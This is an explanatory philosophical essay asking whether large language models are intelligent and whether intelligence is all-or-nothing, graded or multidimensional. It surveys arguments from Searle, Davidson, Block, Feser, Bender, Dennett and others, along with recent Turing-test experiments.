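# Do Large Language Models Have Limited Intelligence, and Is It a Yes-or-No Question?

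## What language models are, and what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and increasingly other material such as images, by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a sequence. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on these models. Since OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, the first to attract wide notice, in 2020, large language models have passed professional examinations and solved competition mathematics, and researchers have argued about what these results show. Some think the models have abilities that resemble human ones, while others think they match patterns in a vast stock of human writing. The dispute is partly about the models and partly about the word "intelligence", which some people use for a property that a thing either has or lacks, others for a quantity, and others as a loose name for several abilities.

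### How developers make a model

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A language model's input is text, and its output is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The network converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers, where a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the passage, the vector can lose the animal features as it passes through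 the layers.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network processes text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words. At each position *i* it computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each candidate token given everything before it. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually appears there. It is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats across the corpus.

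Each time the sentence "Curiosity killed the cat" appears in the training corpus, the update makes "cat" slightly more probable after "Curiosity killed the", until the weights firmly link the phrase to the word. This link is an association, a learned connection between items that tend to occur together. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the phrase to illustrate a step that depends entirely on its particular contents. A rule of logic, by contrast, works the same way whatever its premises are about. One of the main disputes is how much of a model's behaviour consists of such associations.

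Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction. Developers therefore train it further on prompts paired with good answers, and then on people's rankings of competing answers. More recently they have added reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs, to teach models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps help because one pass through the network allows only a fixed amount of sequential computation, and some problems need more. A model that writes down a partial result can use it as input to another pass. All this further training alters the same weights that pretraining set, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing it as a removable filter on top of a neutral core.

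Developers freeze a model's weights once training ends, so in ordinary use it does not learn from its conversations. Anything it appears to remember is either in the text supplied with the current request or in a separate store that the product's software consults. That software can also treat some of the model's outputs as commands, such as to search a database or run a program, and feed the results back in as new input. A model in such a loop is an agent, and it can pursue a task over many steps, although every step is still a prediction of tokens. Tools can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to public genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone who reports what a model can do should therefore specify the tools it had.

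### Why "it only predicts text" settles little

The phrase accurately describes pretraining. People often infer from it that a system trained to predict text can do nothing more sophisticated, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This inference leaves out the later training, which optimises the model for other things. It also mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann make the same point with evolution. Animals evolved under demands as simple as staying alive and reproducing, yet they came to defend territories and form social bonds.

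The comparison with evolution shows only that an inference fails. It gives no reason to believe that any particular model has learned something comparably rich. The training task still matters, since theorists can prove that networks of this design cannot solve certain problems without changes to the architecture or the way they run.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It might have learned a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" from pages containing all three words. Or it might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Both routes give the right word and receive the same low penalty on this question, so finding out which one a model has learned requires examining the trained network, not just the training objective. Researchers who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, found the two-step route, according to Keller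 and Eisenmann. That is one fact about one model, but it is the sort of fact the slogan leaves out. A literal look-up table is also a poor picture of a model, because models can memorise only a limited amount and can produce text that is not in their training data.

### Two questions that people run together

Whether intelligence comes in degrees is a question about what intelligence is, and it is easy to confuse with the question of whether certain machines, language models, have any. Keller and Eisenmann describe researchers who find a puzzle that people solve and a model fails, and who conclude that the model lacks the ability altogether. That conclusion follows only if the ability is all or nothing, which the failed puzzle does not show.

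On the binary view, a system either has intelligence or lacks it. On the degree view, a system can have more or less intelligence on a single scale. On the multidimensional view, intelligence is several abilities, and combining them into one scale requires arbitrary choices. The degree and multidimensional views correspond roughly to what Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call realism and pluralism in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Their strict pluralist goes further, however, and regards any comparison of intelligence across different kinds of system as impossible or meaningless. They also stress that many researchers hold intermediate positions, for example believing in one underlying capacity but testing abilities separately because no good universal measure exists.

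In an interview with Arnold (2026), published as *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane argues that the question is badly formed. He holds that "intelligent", much like "moral" or "rational", is a judgment of how well someone thinks or acts, and doesn't name a hidden nature that science could discover. Someone may be poor at mathematics but very perceptive about other people, and whether that counts as intelligent depends on the context. If Crane is right, bacteria, machines and philosophers can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, though we could still call a particular piece of thinking intelligent or stupid. He also denies, on separate grounds, that chatbots have minds.

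The linguist Emily Bender objects to a different term in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near-future. The essayist Mike Brock makes a narrower complaint in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence, whatever it turns out to be, comes in amounts. He points out that when the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected experts' definitions of intelligence, they found about seventy, no two of which quite agreed.

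None of these views is enough to decide whether the models are intelligent. That also requires a criterion for intelligence, and people who look at the same machines choose different ones. Antipov (2026), in *А ИИ вообще разумен?* ("Is AI intelligent at all?"), summarises *Undark* magazine's interviews with five scientists. The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar defines intelligence as the capacity to learn from data and adapt to circumstances, and concludes that current systems have it. Bender looks for a grasp of meaning, holds that fluent text does not prove it, and finds no convincing sign of thought. Downes (2026), commenting on the interviews in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, suspects that the experts cannot say how humans attach meaning to words either, which would make Bender's criterion hard to apply to anyone. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, observes that even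 people who accept that language models have passed the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, disagree about whether the models show signs of intelligence.

So the answers combine freely. Wealth comes in degrees, and a person can still have none. Similarly, someone might grade systems by how much they invent, a feature that *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) treats as essential to intelligence, and judge that language models invent nothing. That person would hold a degree view and give the models zero. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, come close to the reverse view, that intelligence is all-or-nothing and the models have it. They start from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. Answering, they say, makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone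 who accepts that chatbots answer questions must also accept that they have the whole network of mental states. Their claim is about mental states and applies to intelligence only by extension.

| View of intelligence | Models have none | Models have some |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Failure on a task that people find easy shows that the ability is absent | Cappelen and Dever: whatever answers questions has the mental states that answering requires |
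| Degree | A graded scale of invention, with the models at zero | A place on the scale, perhaps below people and perhaps above them |
| Multidimensional | Wide success is statistical pattern matching, and none of the separate abilities is present | Lin: real competence in some domains, with other human capacities missing |
| Badly formed question | Crane: there is no scale, so no zero on it | Crane: there is no scale, so no amount either |

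Both questions are about intelligence, meaning what a system can do and how it does it. Test scores, studies of a network's internals and records of completed work are evidence about intelligence. Neither question is about consciousness, which concerns whether there is anything it is like to be the system.

### What "limited" can mean

The claim that language models have limited intelligence is ambiguous, and which evidence is relevant depends on its meaning. It may mean that their level of intelligence is low, which requires a scale and invites comparison with people at some stage or standard. Keller and Eisenmann cite a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, who gave OpenAI's GPT-4 forty newly written false-belief tasks, in which one has to work out what a character believes after missing some event. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. This result concerns only one ability,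 and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, but it is the right kind of evidence for this reading because it places a model on a scale where later models can score higher.

"Limited" may instead mean narrow in range. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but nobody calls it intelligent. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* argues from this that intelligence requires some generality, adaptability and transfer to new problems as well as skill. That requirement is disputable. Antipov reports that Anandkumar, who helped build a weather-forecasting system that runs tens of thousands of times faster than traditional methods, regards the discovery of complex patterns in nature as a form of intelligence too, even if the machine thinks very differently from a person. By that criterion, a system can be highly intelligent in a narrow domain. One high score proves little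 about breadth, and the useful evidence comes from tasks unlike those in training.

"Limited" may also mean that a component is missing. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats intelligence as a set of requirements, and provisionally proposes that one of them is representing the world in concepts and causal mechanisms rather than surface tokens. It faults language models for operating on fragments of words. The objection is weak as stated, because although text enters the network as tokens, the Dallas example suggests that something more like a concept can form in later layers.

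Lin's claim that language models lack a body, learning that continues during use, and a stable internal state is harder to dismiss, but it is unclear how much we can conclude from these gaps. Researchers who think of intelligence as one general capacity tend to regard them as engineering problems. Bubeck and colleagues, for instance, called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of a general intelligence, and expected further work to supply what it lacked. Pluralists, as Oldenburg and colleagues describe them, see the same gaps as a basic mismatch between statistical learning and the cognition of living bodies. An agent that combines a frozen network with a notebook it can write to and consult later has some of what the network alone lacks. Whether the notebook counts as part of the system is partly a matter of decision, and that decision can affect whether we judge the system intelligent.

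## Arguments that intelligence is either present or absent

Some philosophers think we don't have to make this decision, because adding memory or tools to a program could not give it understanding. The best-known argument for this view uses the example of programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote in the 1970s. These programs stored general facts about restaurants and used them to answer questions about short stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, such a program could work out that he did not eat the hamburger.

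### Running a program and understanding a story

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when he receives symbols of certain shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and whatever he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. If the rules are good enough, his replies look just like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and from outside his two sets of answers seem equally good. Yet he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. His argument runs:

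1. A computer running a program handles symbols only by their shape, according to rules.
2. A person can follow any such rules, and give the right answers, without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding, the person following it would understand.
4. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

The course notes *Searle* give the shorter version of the argument that Searle later used: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is never enough for content.

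Critics told Searle that understanding has many degrees, and that whether someone understands something is sometimes a matter for decision. Searle agreed, saying that he understands stories in English, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. But he said that he needed only clear cases in which understanding is present and clear cases in which it is absent, and he put cars, adding machines and Schank's computer in the second group. The computer's understanding, he wrote, is not "partial or incomplete; it is zero." His yes-or-no answer comes from the claim that following rules, of any kind, contributes nothing to understanding, so a bigger model or a better test score cannot change it.

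The best reply to Searle is that the whole system, which includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), called the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy wrote that everyone grants that Hyde doesn't know Chinese, but Jekyll may if the process meets certain other conditions.

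A beginner who carried out a strong chess program by hand would produce grandmaster moves without knowing any strategy, so a process can have abilities that the person running it lacks. Searle could accept this and still deny that understanding is such an ability. But then his Chinese room argument does not prove his point, because our sense that nobody in the room understands Chinese comes from focusing on the man who follows the rules. That sense is also less trustworthy at the scale of a large language model. Someone working through a model with 10^12 parameters at one multiplication per second would need more than 30,000 years to produce a single token.

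Searle also considered putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, but he replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols. A program might instead copy every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, but he replied that someone could do the same with water pipes and valves, and the pipes would understand nothing. He still thought that some machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines and believed that an artefact with the same causal powers would think too. He never identified those powers, so we can't use his argument to check whether a new kind of hardware has them.

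### Thoughts that come only in sets

Searle distinguished programs from brains, while Donald Davidson distinguished creatures that have thoughts from creatures that have none. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson asked what makes anything rational, but did not decide particular cases, including whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came about. His criterion was having propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs, desires and intentions whose content could be put in a sentence. These attitudes may be confused, contradictory or false, so even a very foolish person is rational in Davidson's sense.

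The blog Notes from the Wired sets out his argument in steps, which in full are:

1. Any one propositional attitude requires a network of others.
2. Having beliefs at all requires the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires language.
4. So a creature without language has no thoughts.

Davidson argues that having a belief requires a network of other beliefs, and he illustrates this with a borrowed story about a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. We naturally say the dog believes the cat went up the oak. But to have a belief about an oak, the dog would need many other beliefs, for example that oaks are trees and that trees grow. Davidson also argues that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. His example is a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds none. To be surprised, the man must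 notice that what he believed was false, so he must grasp that beliefs can be false. University notes titled *Donald Davidson* trace the conclusion to Wittgenstein, who allowed that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not that it can expect its master to beat it tomorrow.

If attitudes such as beliefs come only in sets, nothing can have just one belief. This premise divides creatures into those that think and those that don't, but it doesn't fix how large the set must be. A toddler's network of beliefs is much sparser than an adult's, and was presumably once sparser still, so the boundary between thinking and not thinking may be wide. Requiring thinkers to have the concept of belief seems to draw a sharper line, but children seem to acquire that concept gradually too.

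Davidson's argument does not settle whether language models are intelligent. He excludes dogs because they lack language. Models produce plenty of text, but whether it counts as language in his sense depends on whether they mean anything by it, which is the point in dispute. Cappelen and Dever rely on a similar network premise when they move from chatbots answering questions to chatbots having beliefs and intentions. A sceptic can use the same premise to argue the opposite by finding an attitude that models lack. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suggested that models lack goals of their own. The commenter argued that a calculator's goals come entirely from its user, and that a model that only waits for instructions is a more versatile calculator. Another commenter replied that researchers have already studied agents that develop their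 own goals, and that companies avoid selling such agents because they would be unpredictable. If that is right, whether a product is intelligent could depend on a choice its maker made for safety reasons.

### Good answers from a machine with no thoughts

Ned Block's argument concerns what a system's answers can prove. Because judges are easy to fool, he first strengthened the Turing test, defining a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) then describes a machine that meets this definition. A large team lists every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random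 and prints its next line.

The machine can answer whatever the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster." He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, not only on whether it can give sensible ones. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that all the skill in the games belongs to the grandmasters. Ben-Yami disagreed in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), arguing that the fault lies in the machine's use of language and not in its inner workings.

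Block's yes-or-no answer comes from his initial definition of "intelligent" as having thought or reason, which sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. However, the quality he says the machine lacks, "richness" of information processing, seems to be a matter of degree. He admits he cannot define it, but says an intelligent system must have at least a minimal degree of it. He also does not think that all programs lack intelligence. He says a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, however clever its designers were.

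*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answered yes, using a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In February 2026, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used Block's machine to object that a large enough look-up table could do any task that runs through a keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He added that we know intelligence from our own case, and credit other people with it because we have reason to think they produce their answers in a similar way. A good answer is therefore better evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person without a phone than when it comes from a computer. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that the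 shop also stocks convincing fakes.

When asked, Maudlin said that no level of performance could persuade him by itself that a system is intelligent. He accepted that a complete table would be bigger than the visible universe, but thought this irrelevant to a conceptual point. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be so big. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which he needed to show. We call the table unintelligent because we know exactly how it works, and to say the same of language models he would have to show that they work in some equally empty way.

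Arithmetic shows that large language models are not complete lookup tables, with an entry for every possible prompt. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and receives a prompt of 100 tokens, about a paragraph. There are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts of that length. A large model has roughly 10^12 parameters. Even if each parameter could hold a whole entry, the model would cover only one prompt in 10^458. A table with 10^12 rows has room for all 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens, but not for all 125 trillion sequences of three.

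Most of those prompts are gibberish, but a table without them would still be far too large for a model to store. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words and assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of a hundred such sentences could then be any of 10^1500 strings. Even the 10^15 single sentences outnumber the parameters by a thousand to one. A model therefore has to compute most of its replies from something much more compact than a list.

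The calculation does not affect Block's conclusion, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute such a claim. The calculation also does not rule out that a model stores many common answers whole and adapts the nearest one to each new prompt. Finding out whether models do this on a given problem requires experiments on them. Nor does being compact show that a program is intelligent. A pocket calculator can multiply any of the 10^16 pairs of eight-digit numbers without storing the products. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. It could respond to anything a person typed, and Block rightly calls it "totally without intelligence."

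### Imitation and the real thing

The philosopher Edward Feser thinks we already know, without experiments, that computers only simulate intelligence. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) first criticizes the definition that Chen and colleagues start from. He argues that it explains intelligence by "cognitive" tasks, which may just mean tasks that need intelligence. He also finds it too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellow metal, which some pyrite would fit. His third objection is that it lists abilities, such as mathematics and language, that result from intelligence but are not its essence. For Feser, the essence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another. His objection to "cognitive" is fair, and anyone who defines intelligence by tasks needs to answer it.

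Feser's own argument is close to Searle's. He argues that an algorithm responds only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings. Because the word "love" usually goes with the concept of love, a sophisticated algorithm can produce text like a person's without grasping what it means. Feser compares AI to stage magic. However astonishing Penn and Teller's tricks are, we know they aren't real magic because they are done by sleight of hand and illusion. He insists that this is a conceptual point and not a hypothesis competing to explain the evidence.

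The analogy to magic assumes the conclusion, because magic by definition cannot work by ordinary physical means and nobody has shown that the same is true of thought. Neurons, too, respond to electrical and chemical signals, not meanings, so the argument also counts against human understanding unless something else supplies the meaning. Searle answered that the brain has special causal powers. Feser answers that the intellect is not wholly material, a view he defends in *Immortal Souls*. A reader who accepts neither answer has little reason to accept the premise about algorithms.

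Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet is a better argument for separating simulation from the real thing, but it doesn't apply to every simulation. A simulated addition gives a real sum, and a simulated proof is a proof if each step is valid. Searle would say that the sum means something only to the person who reads it. He may be right, but the rainstorm example doesn't show this, so we still have to ask where meaning comes from. Feser also counts evidence only against AI understanding. When AI programs make mistakes with nuance, he takes this to show that they understand nothing, but when more data or better algorithms remove the mistakes, he concludes only that the simulation has become more convincing.

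In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reach a similar conclusion from how models learn. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them, until the other, facing an angry bear, asks how to build a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never encountered sticks or bears and has nothing useful to say. Current models give sensible advice in such cases. Bender and Koller can reply that the models' training text covers more situations than the octopus overheard.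 That reply defends their definition of meaning, but the bear example then gives their argument little support.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes a language model as stitching together linguistic forms according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. They argue that its fluent output has no communicative intent behind it and no model of the world or the reader, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This argument gives a yes-or-no answer only for systems that learn from linguistic form alone. Today's models also learn from images and from people's judgments of their answers, and the argument doesn't establish whether such input gives a model a little grasp of meaning or none.

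In her 2026 article, Bender describes "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term from the start, which John McCarthy and his co-authors used in a proposal for a 1956 summer project to group problems as different as programming languages and artificial neurons. People now apply it to chess programs, protein prediction, face matching and chatbots. In her view, giving these purpose-built systems one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. She adds that "intelligence" is ill-defined even in humans, and that the concept rests on race science and the idea that one number can measure a person's mind. Her point about separate systems is sound for chess engines and face matchers, but weaker for a single language model that translates, writes code and summarises documents. And if "intelligence" has no clear meaning, then "models have no intelligence" is as unclear as "models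 have some." Bender's older argument against the models, about meaning, is better and doesn't depend on the word "intelligence."

### Does a known mechanism leave room for intelligence?

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and models as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon from which we get the concept of intelligence, and nobody yet fully understands its mechanisms. Engineers, however, built language models on a known principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci says this principle is enough to explain what a model does, without appealing to intelligence. He does not think artificial general intelligence is impossible, but says that to establish it, someone would have to show that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

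It is hard to see how any machine could meet this demand, since everything a computer does results from its mechanism, including whatever it would do if it were intelligent. If scientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, Vannacci's reasoning would also seem to require us to stop calling people intelligent, unless the concept applies to humans whatever we discover about them. In that case, knowing the mechanism is irrelevant, and the objection rests only on humans having been the original example of intelligence.

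Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, had already answered such arguments. Two of them work at Google, which sells language models. They point out that one explanation makes another unnecessary only if the two compete and the first is better. We explain a person's behaviour by both beliefs and neurons without thinking that we must choose. "It predicts the next token" is also a worse explanation than one based on abilities, because it fits any output. If a model passes a false-belief task because it can track what characters believe, we should expect it to pass quite different tests of the same skill, whereas knowing only that it predicts tokens gives us no particular expectation. Grzankowski and colleagues accept, however, that training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why a model reports having experiences.

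Critics reply that *Stochastic Parrots* needs to prove a negative, that a language model has no model of its reader. A system that learns to predict what people write, or what they will approve of, might well come to represent what people think and want. That is plausible, but it shows only that the absence of such a model is unproven.

Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss the inference that a model lacks an ability because it makes mistakes. They compare it to a tutor's reasoning about a student who does well on the tutor's tests but performs at chance on other people's. The tutor has good reason to suspect that the student memorised the answers. But an isolated failure may have another cause. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words as tokens and have no direct access to the letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.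 People make comparable slips. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer two, although it was Noah who built it. Models have made a similar mistake with the riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon who says "that boy is my son" turns out to be his mother. When the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead, models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. These examples don't excuse a broad pattern of failure, and Grzankowski and colleagues agree that catastrophic errors would be strong evidence against an ability.

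They end by rejecting the choice between a full mind and no mind. On some accounts, a belief is just an internal state with a certain content and a certain role in producing behaviour, and a model might have beliefs in that thin sense without being conscious. They add that people's widespread habit of describing chatbots in mental terms is some evidence for doing so. This evidence is weak, since people responded similarly to ELIZA, and Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. The claim about thin beliefs doesn't depend on that habit, and it is a better reason to doubt that mental states must arrive all together. But it does not answer Searle, who would deny that any state of a program has content. That is a stronger claim than that we can explain the program without mentioning content.

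### Which arguments make intelligence binary

Most of the arguments above are meant to show only that language models have no intelligence, which requires placing them below the lowest case of intelligence. An argument that intelligence is binary would have to rule out intermediate cases.

| Argument | Does it rule out intermediate cases? | What it implies about language models |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's room | No, he grants degrees of understanding | No understanding from running a program, however good the answers |
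| Davidson's network | Partly: no thinker has a single isolated belief, but networks can differ in richness | Nothing until we know whether their output is genuine language |
| Block's table | No, he sets degrees aside by definition and requires a minimum of "richness" | Good answers alone don't prove intelligence |
| Feser's essence | It separates real intelligence from simulation, but doesn't deny that some thinkers reason better than others | None, if algorithms cannot respond to meaning |
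| Bender and Koller on form | No, it says only that form alone teaches no meaning | No meaning, if they learn from form alone |
| Vannacci's known mechanism | No, it concerns when we may infer intelligence | No reason to infer any |

Davidson and Feser come closest to a binary view, since both describe a difference in kind between having thoughts and lacking them. But a person could accept either argument and still hold that intelligence comes in degrees above that threshold, with large differences among systems that have thoughts. Searle explicitly holds a view of this sort, though he is often read as saying that understanding is all or nothing.

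## Arguments that intelligence comes in degrees or in several dimensions

Searle granted that understanding comes in degrees but still held that computers understand nothing. So the fact that some people understand more than others isn't enough to show that a program can have a little intelligence. People also use "not a yes-or-no question" for three different claims, so it matters which one they mean.

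Some people who deny that intelligence is a yes-or-no matter mean that it is a scale with no natural cut-off, like height. A fairground may turn away children shorter than 1.2 metres, but it chose that limit to suit the safety bar, and children don't become a different kind of person when they reach it. Others mean that intelligence has a blurred border, like daytime. Noon is day and midnight is not, but at dusk there may be no right answer. Something can have a blurred border without coming in amounts, since ten in the morning is just as much day as noon. Still others mean that intelligence is a set of separate abilities, like athletic talent. A sprinter and a shot-putter can both be superb, and nobody can say which is the better athlete without deciding how to weigh running speed against throwing distance.

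Decathlon officials compare results across events with tables that convert times and distances into points. At the 1984 Olympics, Daley Thompson finished one point short of Jürgen Hingsen's world record. Officials then adopted new tables, under which the same performances put Thompson ahead of Hingsen.

### How weights change a ranking

Suppose two invented systems take tests of four abilities, each marked out of 100.

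| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 |
| Writing | 85 | 75 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 40 | 80 |
| Making sense of a cluttered scene | 30 | 75 |

An overall score is a weighted sum of the marks, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄, where the weights sum to 1. With equal weights of 0.25, A scores 62.5 and B scores 72.5. Someone who wants help with technical reports might give mathematics and writing 0.4 each and the other two abilities 0.1 each. Then A scores 79 and B scores 69.5. A scores higher than B whenever 35w₁ + 10w₂ is greater than 40w₃ + 45w₄. The test results do not determine which weights to use.

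If A had beaten B on all four tests, however, no choice of weights could have put B ahead. Some rankings are therefore possible even if intelligence has several dimensions. The choice of weights also matters less when abilities are correlated. And someone can argue for a particular set of weights, as Legg and Hutter do with a formula that gives simpler environments more weight.

### Thermostats and half-understanding parts

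John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) is an early and deliberately provocative statement of the degree view. McCarthy argued that it is legitimate to say a machine believes something when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict, repair or improve the machine. He credited an ordinary thermostat with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He said it has no opinions on anything else, including its own beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs such talk to understand a thermostat, but he wanted to start with the simplest case before turning to shared computer systems and programs designed to reason, where talk of beliefs is more helpful.

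Davidson would say the thermostat has no beliefs at all, because he thought nothing can have one belief without having many others. Another weakness of McCarthy's approach is that the usefulness of a description depends on what else we know. An engineer who can watch the thermostat's metal strip bend gains nothing from talk of beliefs. Nobody can predict what a language model will do by reading 10^12 weights, so talk of beliefs is useful there partly because of our ignorance. The fact that usefulness comes in degrees therefore doesn't show that belief does.

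Daniel Dennett gave a reason to think that intelligence comes in degrees. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he described a mind as a team of specialists, each made up of simpler specialists, down to parts so simple that a machine could replace them. The parts in the middle do not fully understand anything, but Dennett thought it misleading to say that they understand nothing. He said that they "sorta" understand, and meant the word as a serious qualifier. For example, a brain area that picks out faces sorta knows what a face is.

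The fact that single neurons understand nothing and people understand a lot doesn't strictly imply that there are stages in between. An arch, for example, stands up only once the last stone is in place. Dennett's argument from ancestry is better. If every mammal had a mammal for a mother, then mammals must either go back forever or never have existed. We can avoid this conclusion by accepting that there was no first mammal, only a long line of animals that were "sorta" mammals. Our ancestors were presumably "sorta" intelligent in the same way, which gives intelligence at least a blurred border. But this argument concerns how people evolved, and a trained network need not pass through the same stages.

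### Judging by conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game to replace it. Rapaport explains that "thinking machine" was then close to a contradiction in terms, because dictionaries defined "mechanical" as acting without thought. Turing expected usage to change, as it had with "computer". He used that word for a person who calculates in his 1936 paper, and by 1950 he applied it to machines too.

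In what became the standard version of Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to pass as the human. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version as a randomised experiment with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. They included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine. They gave some of the language models little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, and asked others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard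 three-party Turing test*, added a run with 15-minute conversations. The figures are the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine over the person.

| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
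| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators cannot reliably do better than chance. By that standard, GPT-4.5 passed easily with the persona and did not reliably pass without it. But even without the persona, interrogators picked the real person only 64% of the time, which is below the 70% maximum that Turing predicted. The test gives a percentage, and someone has to choose what percentage counts as a pass.

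It is less clear that the percentage measures intelligence. The persona, which told GPT-4.5 to be shy and use slang, doubled its score without changing the network, and it is hard to believe that it also doubled the model's intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a machine cannot succeed by simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes against. But nobody told those people to play a character, and Jones and Bergen concede that people given such instructions might have done as well as the model.

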